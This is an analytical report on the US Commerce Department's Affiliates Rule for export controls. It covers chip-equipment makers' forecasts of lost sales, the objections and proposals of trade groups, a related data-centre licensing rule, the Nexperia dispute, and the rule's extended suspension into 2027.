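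ArentFox Schiff recommended waiting a few months before buying software so that vendors could improve their products and, it hoped, competition would lower prices. That advice was sensible at the start of the year-long suspension, but it is less useful now that the suspension is close to its end.

Much less is known about what exporters did. The Council described paused shipments and manual checks while the rule was in force. Another article in the National Law Review said companies had been compiling ownership information since 29 September 2025, and advised them to consider whether to keep using it. There is little public evidence of how many kept using it.

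Exporters of advanced chips must also comply with the separate data-centre rule of November 2026, which BIS (2026) says is meant to stop Chinese companies from getting around chip controls by renting computing power in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides computing power above a set threshold to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The same applies if a customer's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places.

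The exporter therefore has to trace ownership up to the ultimate parent, but it does not have to add up listed stakes. A customer with no listed owners can still count if its ultimate parent is Chinese. BIS also wrote a knowledge requirement into this rule. The licence requirement in the Affiliates Rule has no such wording, which slightly strengthens the case that it imposes strict liability. Data centres that were already serving these customers above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. That deadline is just over five weeks after the Affiliates Rule is due to return.

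## What companies, trade groups, analysts and allies said

Applied Materials and Lam Research, two American makers of chipmaking equipment, gave the clearest estimates of the rule's cost. Each expected to lose about $600 million in sales in 2026. Trade groups objected on broader grounds and asked BIS for changes that it has not made. Supporters of the rule wrote less, but the companies' figures are one of their better arguments.

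### Lost sales of chipmaking equipment

Three days after the rule took effect, Applied Materials forecast in its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2025) that the rule would reduce its revenue by about $110 million in the fourth quarter of fiscal 2025 and about $600 million in fiscal 2026. The first figure is about 1.6 percent of that quarter's revenue of $6.8 billion. The second is about 2 percent of fiscal 2025 revenue of $28.4 billion, or 7 to 8 percent of a year's sales in China.

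The suspension came before most of that loss occurred. On an earnings call on 13 November 2025, Applied's chief financial officer, Brice Hill, said the $110 million of equipment was already built and would ship in the next quarter. He also expected $600 million in sales over the rest of the fiscal year, according to Investing.com's *Earnings call transcript* (2025). Applied had not been building the tools for those later sales because it did not know whether it could ship them. The Reuters reporters S and Chakravarty put the restored sales at about $600 million for the full year, but Hill's answers suggest about $710 million, including the delayed shipments.

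Lam Research expected the rule to reduce its revenue by about $200 million in the December quarter of 2025 and about $600 million in calendar 2026, according to Investing.com's *Earnings call transcript* for Lam's October call. The company forecast revenue of $5.2 billion for the December quarter after allowing for the rule, so the expected loss was a little under 4 percent. The 2026 loss would be about 3 percent of annual revenue if quarterly revenue stayed at that level.

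Applied attributed its forecast loss to "specific China-based customers" and Lam to "certain domestic China customers". A few covered affiliates may therefore account for much more trade than thousands of others in the ownership databases. Both companies treated the sales as lost, which suggests they did not expect BIS to grant licences in time. Nobody can check the forecasts against results, because the rule was suspended for almost the whole period.

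S and Chakravarty reported that Applied cut about 4 percent of its workforce a couple of weeks after its forecast, as export restrictions hurt its business. Hill attributed the cuts to a years-long productivity programme, so they are weak evidence that the rule harmed the company. Applied had also lost much of its access to China before the rule. In Applied Materials' *Q4 Fiscal 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), Hill said US restrictions had closed off the equivalent of about 10 percent of the Chinese market in fiscal 2024 and more than twice that in fiscal 2025. Chief executive Gary Dickerson traced the increase to changes in December 2024 and January 2025.

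Figures from other equipment makers show how much they sell to China, but not what the rule would cost them. The market research firm TrendForce (2025) reported that in early 2025 China provided 34 percent of revenue at Tokyo Electron (Japan), 27 percent at ASML (Netherlands) and 26 percent at KLA (United States). These shares vary considerably from quarter to quarter, so a fall in one is poor evidence of the rule's effect. KLA earned 39.5 percent of its revenue in China in the quarter to September 2025. By January 2026, with the rule suspended, it expected a share of about 25 to 28 percent for the year, according to a summary in Statementdog's *科磊 (KLAC) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*.

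On its October 2025 call, two weeks after the rule took effect, ASML (2025) predicted a significant fall in its Chinese sales in 2026. Chief executive Christophe Fouquet explained this as a return to "more reasonable business" after two or three unusually strong years. ASML still expected its total 2026 sales to be no lower than in 2025.

### The Business Council's survey

In its comment to BIS, the US-China Business Council cited its annual member survey, in which 56 percent of respondents reported losing sales to Chinese competitors because of export controls and 49 percent reported losing sales to other foreign firms. Sixty-two percent named due diligence as a main difficulty in complying with the controls.

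These figures can't measure the effect of the Affiliates Rule because the survey file linked in the Council's comment dates from July 2025, two months before BIS issued the rule. The answers suggest that many members already found customer checks difficult under earlier controls and were losing business to competitors, but the Council gave neither the number of respondents nor the value of the sales they lost. The Council also claimed that the rule had caused "a broad-based decoupling" of US-China commercial ties, but it gave no sales figures from the weeks when the rule was in force.

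### Foreign competitors

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) argued that allied governments have no equivalent to the Entity List. If an American supplier turns away a covered affiliate, a foreign competitor can often make the sale without a licence. The SIA also expected foreign manufacturers to remove American parts from their products to avoid having to keep checking who owned their customers.

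Applied's experience supports the first part of this argument. Dickerson told analysts that restricted Chinese customers could buy from non-US equipment makers "even if they would rather buy from Applied". He was mainly describing earlier restrictions, but the same would be true of this rule. There is less evidence for the second part. Neither the SIA nor the National Foreign Trade Council (NFTC), which made a similar prediction, named a company that had dropped an American supplier because of the rule, but redesigning a product usually takes much longer than the six weeks the rule was in force.

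A lost sale can be the intended result of an export control. If a listed chipmaker's subsidiary can't find a good substitute for an American tool, the control has worked, even though the toolmaker has lost money. But if an equally good substitute is available, the American company loses the sale and the buyer loses very little. The objection about lost sales is therefore strong for common components and weaker for specialised equipment.

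The NFTC proposed to keep renewing the Temporary General License until allies signed "no undercut" agreements, which would stop their companies from taking business that US companies lost. But this would let the allied governments set the timing, and they would have little reason to hurry because their companies gain from the gap between US and allied controls.

### Low-risk goods and inherited restrictions

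The SIA expected the rule to affect mostly EAR99 goods and other lightly controlled items. The US-China Business Council wanted BIS to require licences for covered affiliates only when the item was on the Commerce Control List, and to exempt civilian hospitals. It also proposed a general licence for servicing building safety systems, data-centre environmental controls and refrigerated storage for medicines.

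A blanket exemption for EAR99 goods would create a loophole. Many listed companies need a licence to buy even these goods, and the exemption would let them get the goods through a subsidiary. The loophole matters less when the parent has little use for the goods, as with many hospital supplies.

The NFTC objected that a subsidiary inherits restrictions BIS designed for its parent's activities. For example, BIS applied especially strict terms, known as Footnote 5, to companies that might become involved in making advanced chips. A majority-owned subsidiary in another business would face the same terms, including a presumption of denial. The NFTC asked BIS to exempt affiliates that do not share the parent's conduct and show no other sign of diversion risk.

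BIS could reply that a majority owner can usually make its subsidiary hand over goods, whatever business the subsidiary is in. But under the rule of most restrictiveness, the strictest terms can come from an owner with only a small stake, who may lack that power. The Council proposed applying the foreign direct product rule only if an owner subject to it holds at least 50 percent or otherwise has control. This would fix the problem of small stakes, but two such owners with 30 percent each could escape the rule unless they shared control.

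### Ownership and control

The Council compared two joint ventures. In one, two unrelated listed companies each own 30 percent, so the rule covers the venture although neither owner controls it. In the other, a single listed company owns 49 percent and runs the business through special rights, but the rule does not cover the venture. The Council thought the second venture could pose a greater risk of diversion.

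The example shows that a 50 percent threshold can give odd results. It also gives BIS a reason to extend the rule to the second venture. The Council's proposed test would do this because it would cover any company that a listed owner controls. It would also drop companies that reach 50 percent only through several passive stakes.

A control test would also be harder to apply. Exporters can sometimes find shareholdings in a public register, but special voting rights may appear only in a private agreement. The Council had complained that exporters could not get reliable ownership data, but its proposal would require them to gather more information.

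The SIA pointed out that a covered affiliate can escape the rule by changing its ownership, while a company that BIS listed by name stays restricted until BIS removes it. For example, an owner could sell 1 percent of a half-owned company and keep the same managers. BIS's warning about significant minority stakes partly covers this case, and exporters still may not ship if they know a customer is a front for a listed company. The SIA asked BIS to define "significant" using factors such as board seats, special shares and shareholder agreements to act together.

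### Government work and licence delays

All the trade groups that commented in 2025 complained that BIS had given exporters work that belongs to the government. The NFTC contrasted companies' commercial screening tools with BIS's special agents, analysts and non-public information. The Consumer Technology Association (2025), whose more than 1,200 members are mostly start-ups and small or mid-sized companies, warned that smaller firms often lack the legal and compliance staff for these checks. The Council argued that if a listed company created a subsidiary to avoid controls, BIS could "swiftly list that subsidiary".

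BIS had already found that approach too slow. Exporters, unlike BIS, can also ask a customer for ownership documents before agreeing to a sale. The NFTC joined the Council in asking BIS for a list of known affiliates. The list would save companies from repeating the same research, but it would probably omit deliberately concealed affiliates. BIS would have to make clear that a company missing from the list was not necessarily safe to supply.

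The trade groups also expected the rule to lengthen licence delays. The SIA wrote that BIS had already slowed, and sometimes stopped, processing applications for certain markets. In the Council's survey, 53 percent of respondents named delayed or unclear administrative processes as a main difficulty. The SIA has supported more funding for BIS. More staff would help, but they could not have been hired in time for exporters who needed licences on the day the rule took effect.

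### What the trade groups asked for

The 2025 comments differ mainly on how much of the rule to keep. The SIA would have accepted a narrower version, while the Council's first choice was for BIS to list dangerous affiliates by name, which would have removed most of the rule.

| Group | Delay | Changes to the rule | Help for exporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | At least 60 days | Apply it only to affiliates of listed companies with evidence or a significant risk of diversion | Guidance on minority stakes, joint ventures and how often to repeat checks |
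| NFTC | At least 120 days from 29 September 2025, and a year without enforcement | Keep the 50 percent threshold, add no more lists and limit inherited restrictions | A watchlist of affiliates and faster licences for lower-risk sales |
| US-China Business Council | 120 days from 29 September 2025, and a year without penalties based only on the ownership red flag if exporters did proper checks | List affiliates by name, or limit the rule to sensitive goods and add a control test | A list of known affiliates and 15-day targets for some licences |
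| Consumer Technology Association | Phased introduction or a longer temporary licence | Redraft the rule with industry | Official BIS decisions on which companies are covered |

A 120-day delay would have ended on 27 January 2026. The suspension has given companies almost a year more, but BIS has made none of the other changes.

The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft, Oracle and OpenAI, asked BIS whether the rule would return unchanged in a letter of 3 August 2026, *Request for Meeting Regarding the BIS Affiliates Rule*. It also explained that extra time alone was not enough because BIS first had to issue detailed guidance. Data firms could then identify affiliates, software vendors could add them to their products, and companies could test the results. A delay at any step would delay all the later ones.

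The Alliance also asked for an exception or a delay for subsidiaries registered in "A" Group countries, which include most US allies. An exception would spare many established businesses, but a listed company could exploit it by registering a shell company in an allied country. A test based on where a subsidiary operates would be safer.

### The case for the rule

The trade groups all accepted that BIS should stop listed companies from evading controls. But opponents had more reason to send BIS detailed comments, because their members would bear the costs. The arguments for the rule come mostly from BIS, former officials such as Matt Axelrod, and data vendors with products to sell.

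The sales forecasts strengthen this case. Applied and Lam together expected to lose about $1.5 billion in sales by the end of 2026, so listed companies' affiliates were evidently buying a lot of advanced equipment. The forecasts do not show that any of it reached the listed owners, but a majority owner can benefit from a subsidiary's factory even if the equipment stays there.

Supporters of the rule also have grounds to criticise the suspension. BIS did not explain why a national security risk had become acceptable within six weeks. On Applied's November call, Timothy Arcuri, an analyst at the bank UBS, expected the affected Chinese customers to buy "as much equipment as they can, as fast as they can". Hill replied that the tools would take time to build and that the sales would be spread over the year. Covered affiliates still have a reason to stock up, because they know when the suspension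 will end.

Whether China's concessions were worth the suspension depends on how much diversion the rule would have prevented, which nobody has measured publicly.

### Nexperia and allied industry

Nexperia, a Dutch maker of basic chips used widely in cars, shows how the rule could affect an allied country. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, had been on the Entity List since December 2024, so Nexperia became a covered affiliate when the rule took effect. The next day, the Dutch government used an emergency law to gain power over the company's decisions, citing serious governance problems. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, and European carmakers warned of shortages.

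The rule did not directly cause the shortage, though the timing suggests a connection. Chip shipments stopped because China banned exports, while the Temporary General License still allowed exports to covered affiliates in the Netherlands. But Dutch court documents show that American officials discussed the planned ownership rule with the Dutch government in June 2025 and indicated that Nexperia would probably have to replace its Chinese chief executive to qualify for an exemption. The planned rule therefore put pressure on an ally months before BIS published it.

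Industry groups in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Europe appear to have said much less about the rule than their American counterparts. Lawyers in Tokyo explained it to Japanese clients in Baker McKenzie's *米国：商務省産業安全保障局（BIS）、新たな‟Affiliates Rule”を公表／1年間の施行延期を発表* (December 2025), but this is legal advice, not evidence of what Japanese companies wanted. Those companies have mixed interests. A company like Tokyo Electron could gain sales that American competitors had to give up, but it would also have to check who owns its customers whenever its products were subject to US controls.

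### The November 2026 extension

Press coverage of the extension focused on diplomacy. In *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026), the Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES presented the extension as a reprieve for the trade truce. When China extended its own pause on mineral controls later that month, International Business Times called the move a "two-month lifeline" for American chipmakers. China also continued to suspend stricter checks on the end users of some graphite shipments to the United States.

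With the extension, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered only part of what the Business Software Alliance had asked in August. It gave exporters a new date but did not say whether it would revise the rule or how it would enforce it. The period from the notice's filing on 5 November to 10 January is 66 days, slightly more than the minimum delay the SIA had requested a year earlier. The SIA wanted companies to have that time to prepare for a rule they knew was coming, but exporters now have to prepare without knowing whether BIS will suspend the rule again.
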